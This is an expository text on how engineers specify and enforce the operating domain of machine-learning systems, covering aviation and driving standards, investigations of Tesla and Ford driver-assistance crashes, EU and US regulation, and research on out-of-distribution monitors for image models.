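Whoever writes a validation rule has to know what to require of the data. Lewis and colleagues found that this information often stays with the team that produced the data. In their interviews, 48% of the information gaps about raw data concerned how, when or where it was collected, which engineers need to know to check its source or freshness. For training data, 62% of the gaps concerned the steps used to prepare it, which engineers need to know to reproduce those steps in the live system. These percentages are based on only about 23 and 13 gaps respectively.

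Lewis and colleagues propose that teams write machine-readable descriptions of their data and models so that a tool can compare them. If the model's description specifies Celsius and the sensor's specifies Fahrenheit, the tool can report the conflict before the system goes into use. The descriptions make it easier to share what people know, but they still omit whatever nobody thought to include.

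Dobson and colleagues found assumptions of this kind in the New Zealand pilot by testing the tools on local images and comparing the results with human grading. The natural pigmentation of the retina caused problems, even though the developers of one tool had used New Zealand data. New Zealand also has its own scale for grading retinopathy, whereas most available tools follow American or British standards that do not correspond to it directly. Either problem can occur with a photograph that is sharp, recent, correctly labelled and from an approved camera.

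## Specifying the operating domain: standards, law and results

A retinal photograph can pass every validation rule and still show a kind of eye the designers never considered. Safety engineers try to prevent this by specifying the system's operating domain in advance. Engineers can then derive validation rules from the domain instead of from the faults they happen to remember. Testers know which conditions to cover, and users can find out when to stop relying on the system.

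The idea of an operating domain comes from automated driving. J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. At level 4, the car drives itself inside its operating domain and must reach a safe state without human help if it cannot continue. A level 5 car would have an unlimited domain. The driver of a level 2 car may notice when it leaves its domain, but in an empty level 4 taxi only the system can detect this.

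The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the idea for AI. Its definition, which Dario and colleagues quote, covers the conditions under which an AI component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, place and time of day. SAE's definition applies to a driving system or one of its features, whereas EASA's applies to a component. An airliner might therefore be allowed to land in fog using its radio instruments while its camera-based runway detector is outside its domain. Both definitions describe the conditions engineers designed for, so leaving the domain is not always dangerous, but nobody has undertaken to make the component work there.

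### From a landing approach to a property of an image

"A normal approach in good weather" reasonably describes a domain, but software cannot check it. The vision-based landing system designed by Cappi and colleagues, which Dario and colleagues use as their example, shows how engineers make such a description checkable. A camera photographs the runway, and software works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the picture.

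The first step is to state the conditions for the whole system. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must be landing in clear daylight without fog or rain, inside an imaginary cone that belongs to exactly one runway. The second step is to define the cone in numbers. Besides meeting limits on distance and wing tilt, the aircraft must approach at a vertical angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and be no more than 4 degrees to either side. At the far end, 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away, the height can be between about 213 and 369 metres and the sideways error up to 389 metres. At the near end, 148 metres away, the height must be between about 6 and 10 metres and the sideways error no more than 10 metres.

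The third step is to project these limits into the picture. For a simple camera pointing at the runway,

width in pixels = f × W ÷ d

where W is the runway's real width, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. If f is 2,000 and the runway is 45 metres wide, it will be about 16 pixels wide at the far end of the cone and 607 at the near end. A picture in which that runway is five pixels wide must come from outside the cone.

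The same formula shows why the far limit matters. If the model misjudges the width of a 16-pixel runway by two pixels, a distance calculated from that width alone will be wrong by 600 to 800 metres. At the near limit, the error is only half a metre. Valentin and colleagues warn that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

The other conditions need their own translations, and some translate better than others:

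| Condition for the system | Property of the image | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away | Runway width within a range of pixels | Satellite positioning |
| Wings tilted by no more than 10 degrees | Horizon tilted by no more than 10 degrees | Motion sensors |
| Runway fully visible | All four corners in the picture, with nothing in front | Another vision model |
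| Clear daylight, no fog or rain | Enough brightness and contrast | Weather report, light sensor or image statistics |
| Distinctive markings | Centreline and threshold stripes recognisable | Airport records or another vision model |

The monitor that Dario and colleagues built for this domain could enforce only the cone, because their data set recorded each picture's position and angles but not the weather or lighting. It would therefore have passed a foggy picture taken from a permitted position.

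### Why a domain resists description

Some conditions in the table need another vision model to check them, which points to a fundamental difficulty. Engineers use machine learning for runway detection because nobody can define in pixels what every runway looks like. But the specification includes the condition "the runway is fully visible". This is clear to a pilot, but a program can check it only by recognising a runway, which is much the same task as that of the model the check is supposed to protect.

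Engineers can avoid this by specifying the domain in simpler image properties such as brightness and contrast, but these don't correspond exactly to the conditions people care about. For example, fog lowers contrast, but so does fresh snow on a clear morning. Dario and colleagues identify this as a central problem, since the boundaries set for the system don't always match those set for the data.

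Combinations of conditions multiply the testing required. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost ten million combinations (5¹⁰), and a model that handles dusk, worn markings and a distant runway separately may still fail when all three occur together. An operating domain specified as a list of separate ranges includes every such combination, even those that no one has tested.

The National Academies raise two further problems. The first is that roads and hospitals are open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of vehicle or new diseases without leaving its domain. The system therefore also has to detect novelty, and its makers have to keep updating it. The second is that a system that refuses to work outside its domain needs a detector for the boundary. A car limited to freeways in good weather can use satellite positioning to identify its road, but it may have to judge the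 fog with a camera and a learned model. That detector will make mistakes, and fog is likely to impair it along with the model it protects.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives manufacturers a common structure for describing an operating domain. It divides conditions into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). It also sets a format for stating which conditions a system permits. The standard applies mainly to cars at levels 3 and 4, so it largely excludes the driver-assistance systems that most people use. A description can also follow the standard and still include roads on which the car drives badly.

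UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, addresses that second matter. Its third edition, from 2023, extended it to autonomous trucks. According to the National Academies, developers must build a safety case that supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. For an operating domain, the developer would have to argue that the domain is described well enough, that the system is safe inside it and that the system responds sensibly at its edge. This approach suits open worlds better than a fixed list of tests, but it relies on assessors to notice what the argument leaves out.

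In its guidance for the two lower levels of AI autonomy in aviation, EASA goes further and asks for monitoring of a model's inputs, its outputs and its "situation representation", the internal picture that links the two. In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues still described this guidance as proposed. Their check on runway features is meant to monitor the situation representation, for which they say methods are still lacking.

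Aviation is reluctant to depend on tests because it would take too long to demonstrate the required level of safety that way. Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure. The world's airlines make roughly forty million flights a year, so if each flight lasts two hours, the test would take more than 35 years of all commercial flying. Regulators therefore want a stated domain, a design that engineers can justify within it, and a way to detect when the aircraft or the model has left it.

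### Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

US investigations of driver-assistance systems show the risk of specifying an operating domain without enforcing it. Tesla designed Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers to add safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems were designed for.

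The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation in August 2021. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside more than half because there was too little data, Autopilot was not in use, another party was at fault or the crash was not relevant. From the rest, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The Washington Times (2024) quotes NHTSA's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

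In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars equipped with Autopilot to update their software. The terms of the update, as quoted by Teslarati, include additional checks when drivers use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The update made use outside the operating domain more conspicuous but did not prevent it.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. That number alone is weak evidence that the remedy failed, because two million cars would have some crashes even with a good remedy. A test by the regulator is stronger evidence. With the camera obscured, its testers could find no difference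 between updated and older cars in how soon the warnings began. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse their choice.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026, meaning that they have received the update. The separate recall query was meant to determine how well the update keeps drivers on suitable roads.

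### Driving in glare, fog and dust

A second Tesla investigation concerns poor camera visibility, a limit that can't be shown on a map. Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced system, still requires a supervising driver and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too degraded and warn the driver. This is the kind of boundary detector the National Academies worry about, because it has to rely on the cameras for evidence that they are failing.

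NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla reported the fatal crash, from November 2023, in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis.

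The count of nine crashes is probably too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. The inquiry concerns 3,203,754 cars, according to NHTSA (2026).

On 2 July 2026, about five years after Tesla began to drop radar, the inquiry was still open and the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the denominator for a crash rate. It also asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, in which conditions it hands control back, how long each step takes, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Together, the answers would specify FSD's operating domain for visibility.

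### BlueCruise and the limits of a geofence

Ford enforces part of BlueCruise's operating domain in software. Drivers can use the system's hands-free mode only on mapped stretches of highway that Ford calls Blue Zones, and the car checks its position by satellite. This geofence removes the need to rely on drivers having read the manual. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls it a beneficial safeguard. BlueCruise's hands-on mode is not geofenced and works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

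Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode killed three people in early 2024, both on roads where the mode was permitted. In San Antonio, one hit a stationary car at about 75 mph in the centre lane of a highway at night. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

The cruise control that sets BlueCruise's speed ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, according to the NTSB, or at 62 mph or more, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford chose this because its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The same concern led Uber to delay braking before the Tempe crash. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current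 generation to respond with enough confidence at such speeds in the dark.

Ford had defined the domain by type of road and allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, although the cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles well below that speed. Stopped cars on highways are rare but foreseeable. The geofence worked as Ford intended in both crashes, but the domain it enforced included a situation that the system could not handle. Ford could have lowered the speed limit of the hands-free mode or shown that the car could handle stopped vehicles at 80 mph.

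The NTSB found that in both crashes the driver had failed to respond to the vehicles ahead, the first because of distraction and the second because of alcohol, probably phone use, and possibly cannabis. Ford's cars track the driver's eyes, but a brief glance at the road restarted the five-second timer for the distraction alert. In a reconstruction, investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the car classified a driver looking at it as watching the road.

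The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding according to what the system can handle. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the other car at about 39 mph instead of 74.

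| System | US vehicles under investigation | Crashes | Remedy or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | 2,031,220 | 956 examined, more than half set aside | Recall in December 2023, query about the remedy from April 2024, update on 98.8% of cars by January 2026 |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9, one fatal | Engineering analysis from March 2026, still open in July |
| Ford BlueCruise | 129,222 | 4, two fatal | Engineering analysis from January 2025, NTSB recommendations in March 2026 |

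The crash numbers don't show which system is safest, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the incidents carmakers reported for level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, but most of its reports came from cars that transmit crash data automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

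### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act bases its rules for high-risk systems on their intended purpose, a concept close to the operating domain. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documentation. Because advertising counts, a provider cannot advertise a system for every clinic and restrict it to three makes of camera only in the instructions.

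The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must first remove or reduce those risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could create risks, including foreseeable misuse, and to specify the input data where appropriate.

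Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow its instructions for use. So far as they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". The relevance requirement rules out mismatches such as a knee X-ray sent to a lung model. Representativeness is a property of the data as a whole, so that requirement covers distribution shift.

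The phrase about control also affects who is responsible for unsuitable inputs. A hospital has control over its images because it chooses the cameras and trains the staff who use them. A recruiter has little say in what applicants record, so if someone reads out a German encyclopaedia article in an English interview, the duty to deal with it would fall mainly on the company that supplied the scoring tool.

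None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules and are exempt from most of the Act, so its high-risk duties would not directly apply to European cases like those involving Tesla and Ford.

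### Indications for use in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for indications for use, which state which disease or condition a device is for and in which patients. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a major change to these indications.

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that examines brain scans for a blocked large artery, a cause of severe strokes. The software is meant to move suspicious scans up the queue so that a specialist reads them sooner. The agency was concerned that some users might treat the result as a diagnosis, and reminded them that a patient may have a blockage even when the software flags nothing, and that products differ in which arteries they check. As with the consumer ECG devices that reported a normal rhythm during heart attacks, the input is valid, but the result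 is used to answer a question the system wasn't designed for. A hospital that stopped looking closely at unflagged scans would be relying on the software to rule out a blockage, which its makers had never shown it could do.

The letter was a reminder, and the FDA has limited power to do more. US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its indications if they judge that a patient needs it, but the manufacturer may not promote such uses. A stated domain in US medicine therefore restricts the manufacturer more than the doctor, whereas the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use.

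### Who should prevent a breach?

One view is that users must respect the limits they have been given. No provider can anticipate every misuse, and the driver in Philadelphia was impaired and driving 27 mph over the speed limit. The NTSB found that lack of familiarity was not the problem in either Ford crash, so better instructions would probably have changed little. A provider who had to prevent every breach would also build systems that refuse too much. Thai nurses had a mild form of this problem when software rejected photographs they considered usable. A doctor with an unusual patient may also have good reasons to go beyond a device's indications. Protection can even encourage carelessness. According to research cited by the NTSB, drivers did other things considerably more often with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same maker.

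One argument against relying on users is that people are poor at monitoring automation that nearly always works, as decades of studies in several industries have found. In one study of everyday driving, people using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes before the Williston crash and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. A provider can hardly claim that a breach was unforeseeable when nearly all users break the rule.

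Design also influences how drivers behave. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who felt comfortable treating their level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. What each company built and advertised probably explains part of this gap, since a fixed human weakness would not produce such a difference. Owners of different makes may also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of design alone. NHTSA similarly found that Autopilot's weak controls could lead to foreseeable driver disengagement and avoidable crashes.

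The first view is weakest where the provider has not stated the limit. Ford's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not say that at highway speed the car would stop responding to stationary vehicles. Even a driver who had read the whole manual could not have respected that limit. Much the same is true of FSD if Tesla cannot list the conditions its cameras fail to recognise.

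When a limit is clearly stated, responsibility for a breach depends largely on who can detect it and how easily. A car can easily and reliably determine which road it is on, so the provider has little excuse for leaving that check to the driver. Fog is harder for the car to detect. A driver can often see that visibility is poor before the software can, but may not know how much fog is too much. A provider who relies on the driver to detect fog should at least say so plainly and make sure that someone is watching. A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel, has a much weaker claim against the provider. The law can place duties on both provider and user, as the AI Act does.

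### A domain for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model has no equivalent of the roads, angles and weather that bound a car's operating domain, but its provider can still state some limits. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of such models to tell the companies that build on them which tasks a model is intended to perform, which uses are acceptable, and the type, format and maximum size of its inputs. These limits define the domain only loosely, but software can check some of them, for example by rejecting a video sent to a model that accepts only text and images.

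Most of the remaining limits depend on the application. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants gives it a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the company then counts as the provider and must specify and document the use. It can specify that the tool handles applications in English for office jobs, and that every application must include a work history. These are ordinary conditions on inputs, and the company can test the tool within them.

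People who use a chatbot directly have no such intermediary. The provider could define the domain by conditions on the request rather than by subject, for instance by requiring that the answer not depend on events after the model's training unless the model can search for them. But another language model would probably have to check these conditions, and it would need to recognise inputs that may impair its own judgement, just as a camera has to recognise fog that obscures its view.

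## Tests of monitors that reject unsuitable inputs

When nobody can write a rule that identifies unsuitable inputs, engineers can use a runtime monitor that learns what ordinary inputs look like. The monitor scores each new input and rejects it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Most of these monitors learn only from ordinary data, because nobody has examples of every strange input that might arrive.

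### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, such as the 94% that softmax gave to "pneumonia" for the photograph of a cat. Other monitors use the raw scores behind that percentage, which can distinguish weak evidence from strong. One of them combines all the labels in an energy score:

energy score = ln(sum of e^(score) over all labels)

For the cat's scores of 4, 1 and 0, this is about 4.1. For −6, −9 and −10, which softmax would turn into the same percentages, it is about −5.9. Confidence scores take little extra computation because they need only the model's output. *CORE* (2026) points out that none of them can detect an unfamiliar input that gives the model strong evidence for a familiar label.

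A second kind of monitor uses the model's features, the internal numbers it computes from an input before it scores the labels. The monitor measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. If the features vary independently of one another,

distance² = sum of ((feature − class average) ÷ usual spread)² over all features

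Suppose an input differs from the class average by 2 units on each of two features, and the usual spread is 2 units for one feature and 0.5 for the other. Dividing each difference by the spread and squaring the result gives 1 and 16, for a squared distance of 17. The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class. A simpler design draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, performance differed more between the two main types of image network for feature-based methods than for any other category of method.

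A third kind of monitor reconstructs the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. The score is the difference between the original and the copy, for example the average squared difference between their pixels. An autoencoder trained only on chest X-rays should copy a chest well and a knee badly. This method may fail because some unsuitable images, such as a completely black one, are very easy to copy. Li and colleagues tested a related score from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and found that it could not detect out-of-distribution images.

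### Choosing the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold with ordinary validation samples, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes. Suppose the eye clinic computes distance scores for 1,000 ordinary photographs and sets the threshold just above the 950th smallest. The monitor will then accept about 95% of ordinary photographs and wrongly reject about 5%. This procedure controls how many ordinary photographs the monitor rejects, but it does not show how many unsuitable ones it will catch.

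Researchers often report the area under the curve so that they don't have to choose a threshold. This is the probability that a monitor gives an unsuitable input a more suspicious score than a suitable one. A high value means that a good threshold probably exists, but engineers still have to find it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well engineers can find one without knowing what will go wrong. They exposed each of 24 combinations of monitor, network and image dataset to nine threats, such as blur and unknown kinds of object, and tuned the threshold on four mixtures of data.

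Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same threat the monitor later faced. When engineers did not know the threat in advance, tuning on ordinary data alone worked better than adding a broad mixture of other threats. This is discouraging because monitors are most useful against faults nobody foresaw. If engineers already have examples of a fault, they can often train the model on them or write a rule instead.

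The metric used to tune a monitor's threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a monitor rejects with the share of its rejections that are errors. In 116 of 864 trials, the resulting threshold rejected every image. If the system gets 80% of the tuning images wrong, rejecting everything gives a high F1 score of 0.89. Their alternative also includes the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts, so a monitor that rejects everything scores zero.

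### Detecting strange data and catching errors

Guérin and colleagues tested whether a monitor that is good at spotting out-of-distribution data is also good at catching the model's errors. They used three collections of small pictures, two of objects and animals and one of house numbers, and paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three of the nine sets showed things the model had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks. They used each of the 27 pairs with two networks, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

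The researchers knew which images were out-of-distribution, so before testing real monitors, they simulated a perfect one that rejected all of those images and accepted the rest. When the out-of-distribution images showed unknown objects, this monitor caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It caught a smaller share when the images were altered or adversarial, and it also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly.

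The perfect monitor misses the errors on ordinary images, so the share of errors it catches depends on the model's accuracy and the mix of images. According to Dang and colleagues, who took their networks from the same source, DenseNet was 93% accurate on the collection with ten kinds of picture and 73% accurate on the one with 100. If half of the images are ordinary and half show unknown objects, the perfect monitor catches about 93% of errors with the ten-kind collection (1 ÷ 1.07) and 79% with the 100-kind collection (1 ÷ 1.27). If only 1% of images show unknown objects, it catches about 13% of errors even with the more accurate model. Strange inputs are probably rare in everyday use, so detecting them perfectly may prevent only a small share of all errors.

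Guérin and colleagues then tested six real monitors. Two used the model's features (Mahalanobis distance and boxes), and two used its output (the highest softmax probability and the energy score). The last two combined those output scores with ReAct, a method that clips unusually high internal values. They compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, first on detecting out-of-distribution data and then on detecting errors.

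The box monitor clearly rejected the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at spotting out-of-distribution data. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the researchers counted errors. Success at spotting out-of-distribution data was therefore an unreliable guide to which monitor would reject the most errors. The comparison pools accidental faults with attacks, and it uses thresholds chosen for the best possible F1 score, an advantage that a monitor in use would not have. Even with these limitations, the results count against the usual practice of ranking safety monitors by how well they recognise data from another source.

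A smaller experiment suggests that leaving out images the model itself gets wrong is an easy way to improve a monitor's training data. The data usually includes such images, such as 127 of the 50,000 training images for one network. Excluding them raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its rejections that were errors.

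### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the detection model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately, or reported one that was not there. Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

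The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's recorded position and angles lay inside the permitted cone. The distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. The model-scope monitor used boxes (ranges of values) to enclose the model's internal features from correct detections, and rejected images whose features fell outside them.

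All figures in the table are percentages. The last column, calculated from the others, is the model's error rate on the images that remained:

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
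| Domain and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors rejected almost half of the images the model got wrong, but they also rejected images it got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on the accepted ones. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. The distribution monitor alone was hardly better than chance, and adding it to the other two removed many more images without making the model more reliable on the rest.

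Dario and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, concluding that the monitors complement each other because their gains nearly add up. But monitors that rejected images independently and at random would show much the same pattern. The results better support their claim that the monitors discard too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. That criticism is less fair to the domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the specification even when the model happens to be right.

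A second experiment used test pictures altered with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The domain monitor could not help, because the recorded positions stayed the same. The distribution monitor did much better than before on some corruptions. With the strongest random noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images and the monitor rejected every image, which was sensible. In the thickest fog, the monitor caught nearly all the errors, but it also rejected 66.6% of all images even though the model had got them right.

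Medium frosted blur raised the model's error rate to 38.6%, but the distribution monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as for normal images. The blur evidently changed the four measured properties too little to raise the rejection rate much. A monitor that uses a few simple properties can be very sensitive to one fault and barely detect another that causes more errors.

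The model-scope monitor, the most efficient on normal pictures, caught only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. One likely reason is that it examines the features of whatever the model detects. If noise stops the model from detecting anything, the monitor may have nothing to examine. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the distribution monitor first, so that the model-scope monitor receives only pictures of reasonable quality.

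A better model-scope monitor may be possible. Valentin and colleagues designed one that checks whether the network has found enough features of a runway. The monitor reached an area under the curve of 0.96 using 34 of the 512 components they had identified. They measured this on an artificial data set, so it does not show how many real errors the monitor would catch or how many good pictures it would reject.

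### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that neither uncertainty about the label nor unusual features can show whether an input came from a different source, and that no adjustment to the scores can fix this. If they are right, the experiments so far reflect a more basic problem than a need for better engineering.

Their first argument against distance is that the model may not have learned the features needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had no reason to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the two had nearly the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an area under the curve of 0.537, barely above chance. To find the limit for any monitor of this type, they also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images,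 which a real monitor could not do. Even with this help and a very large model trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained on a difficult test.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a monitor may be unable to identify the useful ones. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set raised the distance method's area under the curve by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one unfamiliar set could make the method worse at detecting another, and choosing the right ones requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

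Monitors that reject inputs when the model's confidence is low make two kinds of error. They can reject a familiar image because it contains several objects and the model is rightly unsure which label to give. They can also accept an unfamiliar image because the model labels it confidently. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A text model that was 96% accurate on its own task accepted over 90% of the examples from two other data sets.

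The usual remedies did not remove the problem. Combining distance with confidence helped on some tests but not consistently. Training the model to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection on most tests of new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered but recognisable pictures, which the model should have tolerated. The researchers also added an "anything else" label to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the new label. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

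Nor is it enough to model how common each input is in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is out-of-distribution depends on a ratio:

how common x is among out-of-distribution inputs ÷ how common x is among ordinary inputs

A monitor can judge an input by the ratio of its probability among faulty inputs to its probability among ordinary ones. A model of ordinary data estimates only the denominator. A photograph that is rare among ordinary inputs may be even rarer among faulty ones, in which case it is probably suitable.

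The best reply judges a monitor by whether it stops wrong answers, the standard that Guérin and colleagues prefer. Uncertainty about the label is useful for that purpose, wherever the input came from. If an ordinary picture contains both a cat and a dog and the model can give only one label, rejecting the picture may be the right decision. Low confidence on an ordinary input, one of the two failures of confidence, is therefore often a success by this standard, but a confident label for an unknown object is an error under either standard.

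In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) partly address that second failure with detectors that use the scores of labels the model did not choose. A photo of a real dog usually gets fairly high scores for related animals such as wolf and coyote, so an image with a high score for "dog" and low scores for related animals is suspicious. The researchers prove that, under simplified assumptions, ordinary training leaves such a signal in the model's scores, but that noise can drown it out. Their training method strengthens the signal.

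The method helped a great deal on one test and only a little on the others. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that got through changed as follows:

| Familiar collection | Similar unfamiliar images, before and after | Very different images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 61% to 30% | 42% to 19% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 55% to 53% | 55% to 53% |
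| ImageNet-200 (200 labels) | 55% to 52% | 33% to 29% |

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that faulty tests can make detectors look worse than they are. One detector had an area under the curve of 0.326, well below chance, at spotting an "unfamiliar" class of office memos. But the model had been trained on memos, and the detector's examples of normal documents included them, so the detector was right to treat them as normal. Retraining the model without memos raised the figure to 0.911. Detectors still fell short when the tests were sound. Across 19 such settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and unfamiliar inputs had areas under the curve of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that had seen only normal data matched it.

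The reply is therefore strongest for errors on familiar kinds of input. Li and colleagues' argument still applies to many input mismatches, because a model given an image of the wrong body part can produce both a confident answer and ordinary-looking features.

### When detection can be learned at all

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* examines how well any method could separate ordinary inputs from foreign ones after training on any number of ordinary examples but no foreign ones. Errors are unavoidable if ordinary and foreign inputs can be identical. The paper proves that detection can be impossible even if the two never overlap.

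Suppose a sensor's valid readings can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and a broken sensor always gives that missing number. However many valid readings an engineer collects, the list will omit almost every number in the range, so it cannot show which one signals a fault. A monitor that rejected every number not on the list would catch the fault, but it would be useless because it would also reject almost all valid readings.

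Detection becomes possible if ordinary and foreign inputs are separated by at least a known distance. The monitor can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a foreign input, and with more training examples it will reject fewer ordinary ones. Detection is also possible if the two kinds do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the frequency of one kind can change between nearby inputs.

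These conditions guarantee success eventually, but not after any fixed number of examples. Engineers can state in advance how many examples are enough only if they also know a limit on how widely ordinary inputs can vary. The paper suggests that detectors may work in practice because real data and standard tests often have such properties. That is plausible, but an engineer working with a new camera or hospital cannot confirm it from ordinary images alone, because the required distance depends on faults that have not yet appeared.

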